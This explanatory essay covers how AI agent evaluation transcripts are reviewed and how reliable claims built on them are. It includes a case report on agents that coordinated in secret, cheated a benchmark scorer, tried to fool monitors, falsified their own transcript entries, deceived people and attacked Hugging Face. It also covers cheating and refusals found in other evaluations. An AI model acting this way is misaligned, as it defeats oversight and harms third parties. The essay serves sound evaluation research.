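# Reporting AI Evaluation Results When Not Every Transcript Has Been Read

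## Transcripts and the ways of reviewing them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In each cycle, the model writes a message, calls a tool, receives the result and chooses its next step. In an agent evaluation, evaluators give the agent a task, let it work and grade what it produces. Developers, governments and customers rely on the results when they decide whether to release or use a model.

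Every test also leaves a written record of what the agent did. These records are now so long and numerous that people cannot read them all, so evaluators pass much of the reading to other AI models, which search, label and summarize the records. A statement in an evaluation report may therefore rest on text that no person has read. How reliable the statement is depends partly on who or what read the records and partly on what it claims, because showing that an agent passed a test takes different work from showing why it cheated on one.

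### What a transcript contains

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines several useful terms. A task is one test, with fixed inputs and a rule for what counts as success. A trial is one attempt at the task, and evaluators run several trials because a model's output varies between attempts. A grader, which can be code, another model or a person, scores the attempt. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, and the outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. What an agent reports in the transcript can differ from the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may finish by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

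A transcript normally contains the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned. It also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers, if the developer makes it available. Many writers call a transcript a log, a trace or a trajectory. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide written mostly by staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. It uses "log" more broadly, for any record that comes from using an AI system, including timestamps and error codes.

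A complete transcript is hard to obtain. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record into inputs, execution and outputs, and each part has gaps. The inputs come from the benchmark (the set of tasks and solutions), the scaffold (the software wrapped around the model) and the company that supplies the model, so it can take work to reconstruct what the agent saw. The outputs should include the grader's rubric and decision. Without them, a reader can see that an answer failed but not why the grader rejected it.

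Logging systems also differ in what they capture. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, checks whether each system records the content of inputs and results, the timing and cost, any reasoning the model exposes, and the permissions in force. Permissions are easy to overlook, but if a log identifies the agent and its action without recording what the agent was authorized to do, nobody can tell from the log alone whether it overstepped. Wang and colleagues conclude that detailed logs do not necessarily supply sufficient evidence. This limit applies however many transcripts are read.

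### The score and the findings behind it

The grader's verdict is the primary score. It is usually a pass or a fail, and evaluators average the verdicts over many trials to get a pass rate. Dubois and colleagues call anything learned afterwards from the transcripts a secondary finding. Such a finding may concern the agent (e.g. whether it refused the task) or the test (e.g. whether a necessary tool was missing).

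AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, which draws on 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, points out that a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why. The agent may have lacked the skill, refused in line with its safety training, or run into a bug in the test. Kirgis and colleagues give a starker example, in which two coding agents receive the same mark even though one failed because of a minor syntax error and the other because it deleted an entire branch of a code repository.

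Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, so when an agent succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut, it matters whether the success would survive a small change in the set-up. Some would object that only the outcome counts and that the agent has still shown ability. The argument seems right for a test used as a forecast, but it has less force where the only question is whether a model can reach some result by any route.

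Another objection to automated review is that the AI models reading the transcripts may themselves be unreliable, so someone has to evaluate them too. Kirgis and colleagues respond that reading a fixed stretch of text for one specified behaviour is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is an unreliable agent may still be a competent reader. This is plausible, but the argument is only about relative difficulty, and only measurement can show how well a given model reads. The argument is also weaker for a model that searches a thousand transcripts on its own initiative, because that model is itself acting over many steps.

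### Why nobody reads everything

Language models process text in tokens, fragments that average roughly three quarters of an English word. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents across several benchmarks, covers 21,730 runs and more than 2.5 billion tokens of calls to language models. Single runs have also become very large. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a transcript-analysis tool from AISI, examines one attempt at a machine-learning research task that generated almost 13 million tokens. The lead agent deployed sub-agents (further AI agents working on its instructions) 79 times. That delegated work produced 89% of the tokens, so a person who read only the lead agent's part would have missed most of the text.

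Some of this growth is deliberate. AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stops early will underestimate what the model can do. The budget measures tokens spent, not transcript length, but longer runs generally produce longer transcripts.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face, drew on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. To illustrate the scale with round, hypothetical figures, suppose there are 1,300 transcripts of 2 million tokens each.

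- The set holds 1,300 × 2,000,000 = 2.6 billion tokens.
- At 0.75 words a token, that is 1.95 billion words.
- At 250 words a minute, reading them takes 7.8 million minutes, or 130,000 hours.
- A person who reads for 2,000 hours a year needs 65 working years.

The assumed speed of 250 words a minute suits ordinary prose but is too fast for much of a transcript, which is code and program output. A practised reader would save time by skipping some of that. Neither adjustment changes the conclusion much. If every transcript were a tenth as long, reading them all would still take six and a half years. At the original length, one transcript takes 100 hours, and even a sample of one in a hundred (13 transcripts) would take one person about eight months.

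Reading transcripts takes many hours. Pilditch and colleagues note that the reader also often needs scarce expertise in the subject, and has to connect events that are far apart in a transcript. Meanwhile, new models keep arriving, each with more transcripts to review.

### Levels of review

Reviewers can examine transcripts in several ways short of a careful reading, and they often use more than one on the same set. Kinds of review can't quite be ranked from least to most thorough, because they differ in both coverage and depth. A keyword search covers every transcript at almost no depth, while a person reading in full examines very few transcripts in detail.

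At the lowest level of review, nobody has read the transcript. The evaluator has the score and perhaps some metadata, such as the number of messages, but does not know how the agent reached its result or whether the task worked as its designers intended.

Keyword search is the simplest form of scanner, which is any automated method that looks for a pattern in transcripts, by keyword, by rule or by language model. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that a model is aware of being under evaluation, and for attempts to call unavailable tools. Dubois and colleagues suspected that agents were failing security exercises because they refused to do them, so they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but further reading turned up clear refusals in other words.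 A keyword search therefore can't show how often the behaviour occurs in different wording. Nor does it show whether each hit is a real case, since an agent can write "sorry" about a typing error. The method is more reliable when the target is itself a recorded event, such as a standard error message.

The third level is labelling by an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that assigns a label or score to a transcript. Dubois and colleagues replaced their word list with such a judge and gave it four categories, ranging from an agent that earnestly tries the task to one that refuses persistently and never attempts it. Every transcript the judge processes gets a label, but nobody yet knows whether the label is right or what behaviour the categories leave out. A label can also cover something narrower than its name suggests. In *Transect*, the standard labels for sub-agents describe the work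 that the lead agent asked for, which may differ from what the sub-agent did. Evaluators sometimes run a judge several times, or run several judges, and look for agreement. Agreement shows that the labelling is stable but, as Pilditch and colleagues stress, not that it is correct. Checking correctness requires comparing the labels with something outside the judges, usually an expert's verdict.

An automated summary is a model-written account of one or more transcripts. In the simplest case, an evaluator pastes a transcript into a chat window and asks why the agent failed. At the other extreme, an AI agent searches transcripts on its own and writes up what it finds. METR, which used such agents for most of its reading, calls them analysis agents. A summary is much more detailed than a label but harder to check. A person can check a label against its definition, but a summary depends on what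 the model chose to mention, and the reader cannot see what it left out. Quotations from the transcript help a person find the passage, but the model chose those too.

In a spot check, a person reads a small selection of transcripts or passages to test an automated finding. The selection method determines what the check can show. Dubois and colleagues describe random samples and purposeful ones, such as runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps. They also describe reading only part of a transcript, either the start and end or the five turns on either side of a moment of interest. The person doesn't know what the unread text contains. If the person opens only transcripts that a scanner flagged, the check can show whether those flags were right but not whether the scanner missed other cases.

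The last level is a full reading by a person. This is the most thorough form of manual review, a term that also covers a person's reading of stated parts. Even then, Anthropic notes, the quality of the review can vary with fatigue and between reviewers. Readers also cannot recover what a transcript leaves out, and METR found that most of its transcripts were missing a small amount of the agent's activity.

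### Five kinds of claim

An evaluator who has done some mixture of this reading may go on to make claims of five different kinds.

A score is the grader's result. For example, AISI reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of its 10 attempts. An evaluator can report this without reading a transcript, but may have to read one to find out whether the grader was right. The choice of score also matters, because the same agent can look good to a user who needs one success and mediocre to a user who needs consistent success. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has only about a 42% chance of passing three in a row.

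A rate is the share of transcripts in which some behaviour occurs. In AISI's cybersecurity study, for example, one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Calculating a rate requires checking every transcript, or every transcript in a representative sample, for the behaviour. Wrongly counting transcripts as refusals, or missing real refusals, distorts the rate.

An episode is something that happened in a particular transcript. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a flight-booking task and so "failed" the test as written. One transcript is enough to support this if someone can point to the passage, but it does not show how often models do such things. Anthropic also says that the agent found a better solution for the user, which is a judgement about the episode and needs its own support.

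An absence is the claim that a search found no cases. In the *Transect* example, an LLM judge gave each of the lead agent's 580 outputs one main label for the research activity it represented, and the label "Analysis design" never appeared. The agent may have done no such work, or it may have done some in passing, within outputs that the judge labelled as something else. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. The burden of proof is nearly the reverse of that for an episode. Kirgis and colleagues use database deletion as their example of a rare event. A person can easily confirm each case the search finds, so the main risk is that the search missed some.

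A transcript records an agent's commands directly, but a reader always has to infer the motive from the pattern of actions and from the chain of thought, where there is one. For example, METR judged that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Several explanations may fit the same record. The research agent in *Transect* spent very few tokens on coming up with ideas, and Pilditch and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the agent preferred tractable work, the scaffold gave scientific work too little support, or the scientific reasoning took place where the transcript did not capture it. They say their tool cannot distinguish between these by itself.

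## A case report: the Hugging Face investigation, read mostly by AI agents

METR and Redwood Research published their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack on 26 August 2026. They used almost every level of review, from keyword searches to close reading by a person, but AI agents did most of the reading. They recorded how they worked, which results they had little time to read and which mistakes they caught, so outsiders can see where this kind of review goes wrong.

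In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a place where they could leave each other messages, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. They soon worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They wrongly expected that a model would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they spent days looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the scoring worked. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest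 the next day.

### Three visits to OpenAI

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, and how the agents acted, reasoned and worked together. The agreement left out some obvious questions, such as how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in API credits for using OpenAI's models.

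The original plan was a single visit on 30 and 31 July. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. OpenAI then added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on 31 July. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which together made up about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The investigators reported that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. After that visit, they warned that their 285 or so transcripts seemed to cover only a minority of the activity. OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30%. For the last visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Allowing for overlap, the investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts, and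 a check on 100 sampled messages suggested that little was missing.

The investigators had limited access. An unreleased OpenAI model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not run it because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also did part of the writing off the premises, where they could no longer look things up. In one anecdote, an agent seems to agree to an experiment that will almost certainly ruin its own task. METR cannot say for certain whether the agent went through with it, because the notes do not show whether the analysis agent checked.

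The investigators had difficulty making sense of what the analysis agents wrote. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which METR describes as often hard to understand and often lacking any emphasis on the most important findings. Reading speed was not the obstacle, because OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. At that rate, models could process the 2.6 billion tokens of the earlier illustration in six and a half minutes.

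The last batch of transcripts changed the investigators' understanding of what the agents had been doing. Ajeya Cotra later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that before the third visit, the investigators knew that agents had names and told each other to wait or go ahead, but not whether this had a function or was a kind of play-acting. "PHASEONE", a word that kept turning up in the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators had thought it was a stage in some project. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that the team learned about this coordinator, the broad structure of the agents' projects and the falsified records only on the third visit. Much of it became reasonably clear only on the final day.

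A report based on the second visit would have missed several of the main findings, however well anyone had read the 285 transcripts, because most of the evidence connecting the projects was in transcripts the investigators did not yet have.

### From sweep to report

The investigators' main tool was what METR calls a classifier sweep, in which a scanner searches every transcript for one kind of behaviour. The scanner was GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. Sol's cybersecurity filters interfered with the work until OpenAI gave the investigators access without them.

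Sol received each transcript one context window (the text a model can process at once) at a time. For each window, it listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, if any. It explained what was happening in each entry, added a subcategory where one applied, and rated the entry from 1 to 5 for importance or interest, with a justification. The investigators had drawn up the rating scale with help from AI.

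An analysis agent, also running on Sol, then read the sweep's highest-rated entries and some random ones, including at least a few from each subcategory. It searched parts of the relevant transcripts and sometimes had a sub-agent read a whole transcript and answer questions about it. Then it wrote one or more documents on how common and important the behaviour was, with the most noteworthy anecdotes.

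At the end, human investigators read at least some of the write-ups and opened selected transcript passages, most of which an analysis agent had pointed out. They also read many messages from the board, some randomly chosen chunks of transcripts, and some passages that OpenAI's researchers recommended.

Each stage passes on only a small part of what it receives. If Sol left a passage off its list, it had little chance of reaching a person except through the random chunks, and METR does not say how many of those anyone read. A rating of 5 means that the model judged an entry to be important, not that it was likely to have understood the entry correctly. An analysis agent that starts with the 5s will therefore collect the most striking entries, including any that are striking because Sol misread them.

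On the first visit, the investigators ran their scans on only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time. By the end, they had run twelve sweeps over the full set. Some conclusions in the published report are still based on the small early samples, including that agents generally recognized the attack as outside their task.

| Target of the sweep | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Joining the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 agents took part |
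| Communicating outside the main message board | Several other channels came to light |
| Deleting or changing messages | Some agents tried; METR saw no success |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No other major target apart from OpenAI itself; investigators read the write-up quickly |
| Working on large joint projects | Investigators had little time to read the write-up |
| Forming teams and coordinating | Investigators had little time to read the write-up |
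| Helping other agents without clear benefit | Many examples |
| Deceiving people | Some examples, such as innocent descriptions of malicious code |
| Evading automated security checks | Investigators had little time to read the final version and took anecdotes from an earlier run on about 285 transcripts |
| Tampering with transcripts | Many attempts; follow-up work found at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries |
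| Manipulating the chain of thought | No evidence |
| Alerting people to the misconduct | Ten hits, of which three to six were real; no agent acted on the idea |

Joint projects and team structures are central to METR's account of the incident, so it is surprising that the write-ups on them went largely unread. The account relies heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which is decent evidence that the projects existed. Nobody knows whether the unread write-ups contain cases that would complicate the account. The finding about other hacking targets is weaker, because it is a claim of absence and the investigators based it on a quick reading of what a model had written.

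The investigators also had no time to carefully inspect the labels behind one of their main conclusions, that agents attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn about the scorer. Analysis agents labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them. They judged this to be the main motive for around 60%, and obtaining task solutions or other agents' transcripts to be the main motive for roughly 30%. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. Passages from the chain of thought support the labels, and the conclusion may well be right. But nobody carefully checked the labels used to calculate the percentages, and agents that joined during the busiest hour may have had different reasons from the ones that started the attack.

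### Errors that came to light

METR gives three reasons to be wary of its reliance on analysis agents. The agents may have made errors that nobody caught, their biases probably influenced the investigators' impressions, and the agents may have been deceptive. The evidence is strongest for errors.

One analysis agent drafted a figure from data with a large part missing, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another compared two sets of transcripts and reported several differences that it had made up. The investigators also asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up when checked, but it did find some real conflicts between agents.

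At least one count was also wrong. To work out what the agents were doing hour by hour, the investigators had Sol pick out the most important messages each agent had written or read. The resulting database held about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, but the board held only about 70,000 messages and files. METR suspects that Sol counted some messages twice and, more often, counted messages that agents had tried and failed to post. The excess was easy to see because the board provided an independent total, but METR reports no comparable check on the figure of 700 attackers.

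In the most serious miss, an early sweep for deception did not detect that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. The investigators found examples during follow-up work and added a sweep for tampering, which led them to the 96 affected transcripts. The new sweep still missed several cases, including one by the agent that had set up the message board. METR thinks this happened mostly because the falsification was complex and took place in background processes that were hard for Sol to track.

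The question may also have been too narrow. On the second visit, the investigators had asked about deceiving people, but the agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer. The writer Robin Sloan criticizes the method on these grounds. He argues that a model that reads documents to answer a question returns an answer to that question, while a person who reads them also comes away with new questions, which matters a great deal in an investigation. The deception sweeps fit his criticism fairly well, but they also show that the problem can be partly fixed, since the investigators noticed something unexpected in the follow-up and wrote a new sweep for it. The open-ended search was meant to have an agent notice unexpected things, and it produced some real findings along with many claims that failed.

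This investigation shows that analysis agents make errors like these, but not how often. METR does not say how many of the agents' claims it checked or what share of them failed, and the errors it lists are the ones somebody happened to find. The conditions were also extreme. The transcripts were very long, the agents wrote to each other in a clipped shorthand full of private names, and the investigators had six days on site. An evaluator with fifty short transcripts and a week to spend on them could expect to catch far more of the mistakes, so it would be wrong to apply a general verdict on automated review from this case to that one.

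### A model that reads its own kind

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and was also one of the models under investigation. It accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the incident, and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the last batch recorded its own runs. The overlap may have been greater. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra for the Dwarkesh Podcast, understood from OpenAI's report that the main model in the attack was a version of Sol with extra training in persistence. If so, Sol was closely related to nearly every agent it read about.

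The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript without questioning it. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described the change as something innocent. The analysis agent did not explicitly say in its write-up that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR calls the analysis substantially misleading.

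The investigators then had another analysis agent review the case. It suggested that the original write-up may have overstated the problem, because the agent under review had the other agents' approval and, for all it knew, the repository owner's as well. This second opinion was further from the investigators' own judgement than the first. Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement between judges does not establish correctness. Their warning applies here too, since a second reading by the same model can repeat the first one's fault or add to it. METR saw no sign that either analysis agent was lying.

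This bias is hard to correct for because it may run in two directions. METR worries that Sol's anecdotes and summaries were too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, and that they exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. A reader who assumes that everything was a little worse than described would adjust the account of the deception in a sensible direction, but might make the account of the teamwork less accurate. METR also expects other slants that are hard to predict.

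The investigators noticed no lies from Sol, but they are not confident they would have detected any. They had some reason for concern, because Sol had worked with other agents on activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made further cooperation more likely. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if Sol had tried to hold back the most worrying material, the investigators would have found it very hard to tell. She called the method "completely not robust" to that possibility, though she did not think it had happened.

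The evidence that Sol covered anything up is weak. It surfaced much damaging material, including the attack itself and the efforts to tamper with transcripts, and a model intent on protecting the agents could have hidden more. This makes a wholesale cover-up less likely, but it doesn't rule out selective omission, which would leave no trace in the write-ups. A model from another developer could have provided a partial check. It might share some of Sol's faults, but it would have had less in common with the agents under investigation. METR describes no such check, and the other model it names as a classifier, GPT-5.6 Terra, also comes from OpenAI.

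### Entries that the agents falsified

About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. The agents had found ways to falsify the record of a tool call, so a transcript could show one command when the computer had run another. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. When the agents reasoned about tampering, they had an imagined scorer in mind, and never human readers in the cases METR saw. But the investigators were using these same transcripts as evidence.

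The tests were easy to spot partly because the agents did not alter their chain of thought. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that an agent would reason about falsifying an entry, the recorded output would then not match the command, and the agent would remark that the method had worked. An evaluator without access to the chain of thought would have had only the mismatch as evidence, and a more careful agent might not have left a mismatch.

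If a transcript entry is false and nothing else in the transcript reveals it, neither a human nor an automated reader can detect it by reading more closely. The evaluator needs a separate source that the agent could not reach, such as another computer's logs. Reviewers usually check the rest of a transcript against its tool calls, which are normally the most reliable part, so a falsified call undermines those checks.

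The investigators had a second source, the message board, but agents may have altered it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator rights over systems that hosted the board, which probably would have let them delete or change messages. METR cannot rule out that agents altered the board in any important way, but considers it unlikely because it saw them try to delete messages without success and they had little reason to do it.

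METR also argues that large-scale hidden falsification is unlikely. The tests it found were far cruder than tampering that erases its own traces, and agents progressing from one to the other should have left some intermediate cases. The investigators looked for such cases and found none. They also saw no messages on the board announcing successful tampering of this kind, although they did not search thoroughly. The argument is sensible, but it depends on a search by a model that had already missed several of the crude tests. The 7% is best read as a minimum, and METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher.

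The share of agents interested in tampering is even less certain. METR puts it at 20% or more, based on a sweep that seems to have applied its definition narrowly. Earlier estimates used looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer, and came to around 50%.

### Whether people could have done better

METR defends its use of analysis agents by saying that a similar investigation would otherwise have been completely infeasible in the time available. It also believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written better calibrated, more useful reports, but that would have taken years or decades. In practice, the alternative was for three people to read a handful of transcripts. They would have understood those transcripts better, but they would probably have missed most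 of the coordination, which only becomes visible across hundreds of runs.

That is a good reason to use analysis agents, but it does not make any particular statement in their write-ups more reliable. To compensate, the investigators adjusted their instructions to the agents as they went, which improved the results somewhat. According to Greenblatt, they also asked the agents to set out each argument with its evidence so that a person could judge it, and did their best to check the most important claims by hand. But short passages were often hard to interpret without a lot of the surrounding text, and METR acknowledges that the investigators had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent. METR is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

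The phrase "in the time available" also matters, because with more days the investigators might have read everything their own agents had written, though still not all the transcripts. If a page holds 500 words, a thousand pages at 250 words a minute take about 33 hours, or 11 hours each for three people. That would have covered the neglected write-ups on joint projects, team structures and security checks. Checking those write-ups against the transcripts would have taken much longer. The lack of time explains why the investigators left this work undone, but the next investigation may have more time.

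Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", from "slop", slang for low-quality AI output. He found the analysis agents' work often incomplete, wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The agents in the incident were hard to follow, as expected, but the analysis agents were about as capable and still struggled to explain what had happened. One reason he gives is that a single analysis agent can take in only a tiny fraction of the transcripts and depends on sub-agents for the rest. It may have as much trouble getting useful work out of them as the investigators had getting useful work out of it.

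Greenblatt concludes that incidents are becoming harder to understand, even with the help of better models. That is an impression from one incident, which can't establish a trend. His explanation of why this case was easier than it might have been is better supported. The agents reasoned in ordinary language and were mostly not much more capable than people, and the investigators had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the models that helped them. Even so, he says, the investigators found it difficult to understand events precisely. He is more confident about the overall story and about how the agents reasoned, in aggregate, on a few important questions, such as whether they knew their actions were unwanted.

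## Evaluation results that changed once transcripts were examined

The Hugging Face investigators read transcripts to find out what had happened, but evaluators more often read them to check whether they can trust a test result. In several published evaluations, their findings led them to recalculate a score, withdraw it or attach a serious warning to it.

### Failures that did not show a lack of ability

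An early example is METR's 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o. METR ran the agent ten times on each of 77 tasks, and trained annotators then reviewed 152 of the failed runs and identified the most important mistake in each. METR judged that 68 of these mistakes (45%) reflected real limits of the model. Another 78 (51%) looked "spurious", meaning that a general improvement to the agent would probably fix them. The remaining six needed task-specific fixes.

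The score stayed the same, but it now looked more like a minimum. If half the failures are easy to fix, a developer could get a noticeably better agent from the same model with more work. METR tested this on ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. Its staff rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one was free of the mistake, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. METR doesn't report how many of the ten succeed when simply rerun, so some of the four might have succeeded on a second try anyway.

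METR also reports that people read 152 of the failed runs. There were at most 770 runs in total, so they read about a fifth of the failures or more, and outsiders can judge the percentages with that in mind.

AISI studied 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts, in which nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times. The models came from two developers, and AISI anonymized them as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5. The headline score was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The newest model from each developer scored 55%.

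AISI's staff first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks. AISI does not say how many people read them, and it acknowledges that a stricter sampling procedure could have put statistical limits on how common each problem was. The reading still raised suspicions that AISI could then test on the whole set with simple counts. For instance, Model B4 seemed to refuse a lot. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were some version of an apology and a refusal. B4 usually entered the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

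The effect of the refusals on B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks. Suppose B4 has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries. With ten attempts, it has an 89% chance of at least one success. If it refuses three of the ten, the chance drops to 79%. But if it refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks, it cannot score above 70% overall, however able it is. AISI's evidence suggests that the refusals were concentrated on certain tasks. On seven of ten tasks that no model had solved, B4 hardly used its two main programming tools.

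AISI then used an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, to look for agents that gave up without openly refusing. It gave the judge one message at a time, because it had found the judge less reliable on whole transcripts. On the unsolved tasks it scanned, between 20% and 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 contained a claim that the task was impossible, a request for more information or instructions for the user. AISI spot-checked positive and negative results but says a statistical check would have been better.

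A keyword search found a standard refusal phrase in 10% of B5's transcripts, while the judge tagged a negligible share of B5's messages. These results are compatible because the search counted whole transcripts, and a single refusal among hundreds of messages is enough for a transcript to count. The 10% therefore doesn't show how often B5 abandoned a task.

AISI concluded that B4 might have solved many more tasks, but could not say whether B4 was able to solve the ones it had never attempted. AISI did not publish a corrected score for any model. Doing so would have required finding a way to remove the refusals and then doing more runs.

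Failures can also come from faults in the test. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 simulated customer-service tasks, and scored agents by their chance of passing the same task five times in a row. They began with tasks that agents almost always failed, especially those on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Two LLM judges decided whether the agent should have passed, using the transcript, the agent's answer and the official answer, but without seeing the grade. The researchers then checked the questions by hand.

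A review found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score across models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

This is the clearest case of a result that changed, but the doubled score needs careful interpretation. If the 25 sound tasks average 40.0% and all 50 average 20.8%, the faulty ones must average 1.6%, so removing them is almost the same as removing 25 scores of zero. Kirgis and colleagues say the original result understated the agents' ability by about half, which assumes that agents would do as well on the repaired tasks as on the others. That assumption may be right, but nobody repaired the tasks to test it. The search also started from low scores, so it was better at finding faults that lowered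 scores than faults that raised them. The faults do seem real, and Kirgis and colleagues later discovered that another team had already reported many of them.

### Successes that agents did not earn

In December 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI, published the results of a search for cheating in its old evaluation transcripts. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. By this definition, an agent that finds the answer online to a hacking puzzle has cheated even if nobody told it not to look. CAISI's instructions for one benchmark did not forbid this.

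CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three LLM judges read each transcript along with the task's intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. Each judge rated its confidence in any cheating it found from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5. Reviewers then validated every reported case in which cheating had led to a successful solution. CAISI does not say how many reviewers took part or how many transcripts the judges read.

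Agents succeeded by cheating in a small share of transcripts. The share was 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, agents succeeded by looking up a later version of the code in 0.1% of transcripts and by satisfying the tests without fixing the bug in 0.2%. The highest share was 4.8%, on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where the agent has to attack a server through one specified vulnerability and some agents got the required effect by other means. Hamin and Edelman present all of these figures as lower bounds, which seems right because people had confirmed the reported cases but the judges may have missed others.

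An average over models can hide which model cheated. The 0.2% cheating rate on SWE-bench Verified comes from five runs, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. That model attempted 498 runs, so it cheated in 1% of them, while the other four models CAISI names cheated in none. One percentage point rarely changes a decision about a model, but it could reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

CAISI also found that agents tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. This claim has weaker support, because CAISI describes human validation only for the successful attempts.

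CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* mainly reports changes to the tests. Coding evaluations now run offline, cybersecurity evaluations allow only approved websites, and several sets of instructions have clearer rules. CAISI also learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access. CAISI had allowed access, so the scores were not strictly comparable. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify a setting.

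*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* excluded every result from one scaffold after its researchers examined transcripts from τ-Bench Airline and found that the scaffold's instructions contained actual test examples. By then they had finished and paid for the runs. The researchers also ran an LLM-based tool called Docent over 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, about 7.5% of their 21,730 runs, and checked by hand a sample of the transcripts it flagged. On one of these benchmarks, which involves web research, they found eight runs in which agents had located the official answers online.

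A review that finds one serious problem can easily miss another. Kirgis and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the leaderboard, later found 25 faulty tasks in the benchmark this inspection covered. These tasks affected every agent that took the test, whereas the leaked examples invalidated one scaffold's results.

Cheating has since become easier to find. In July 2026, AISI reported that all five advanced models in a study of cybersecurity tests had attempted to cheat. The study included 475 runs per model, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). AISI used an LLM to look for cheating and tested the LLM against examples that people had identified. Like CAISI, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

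### Three time horizons for one model

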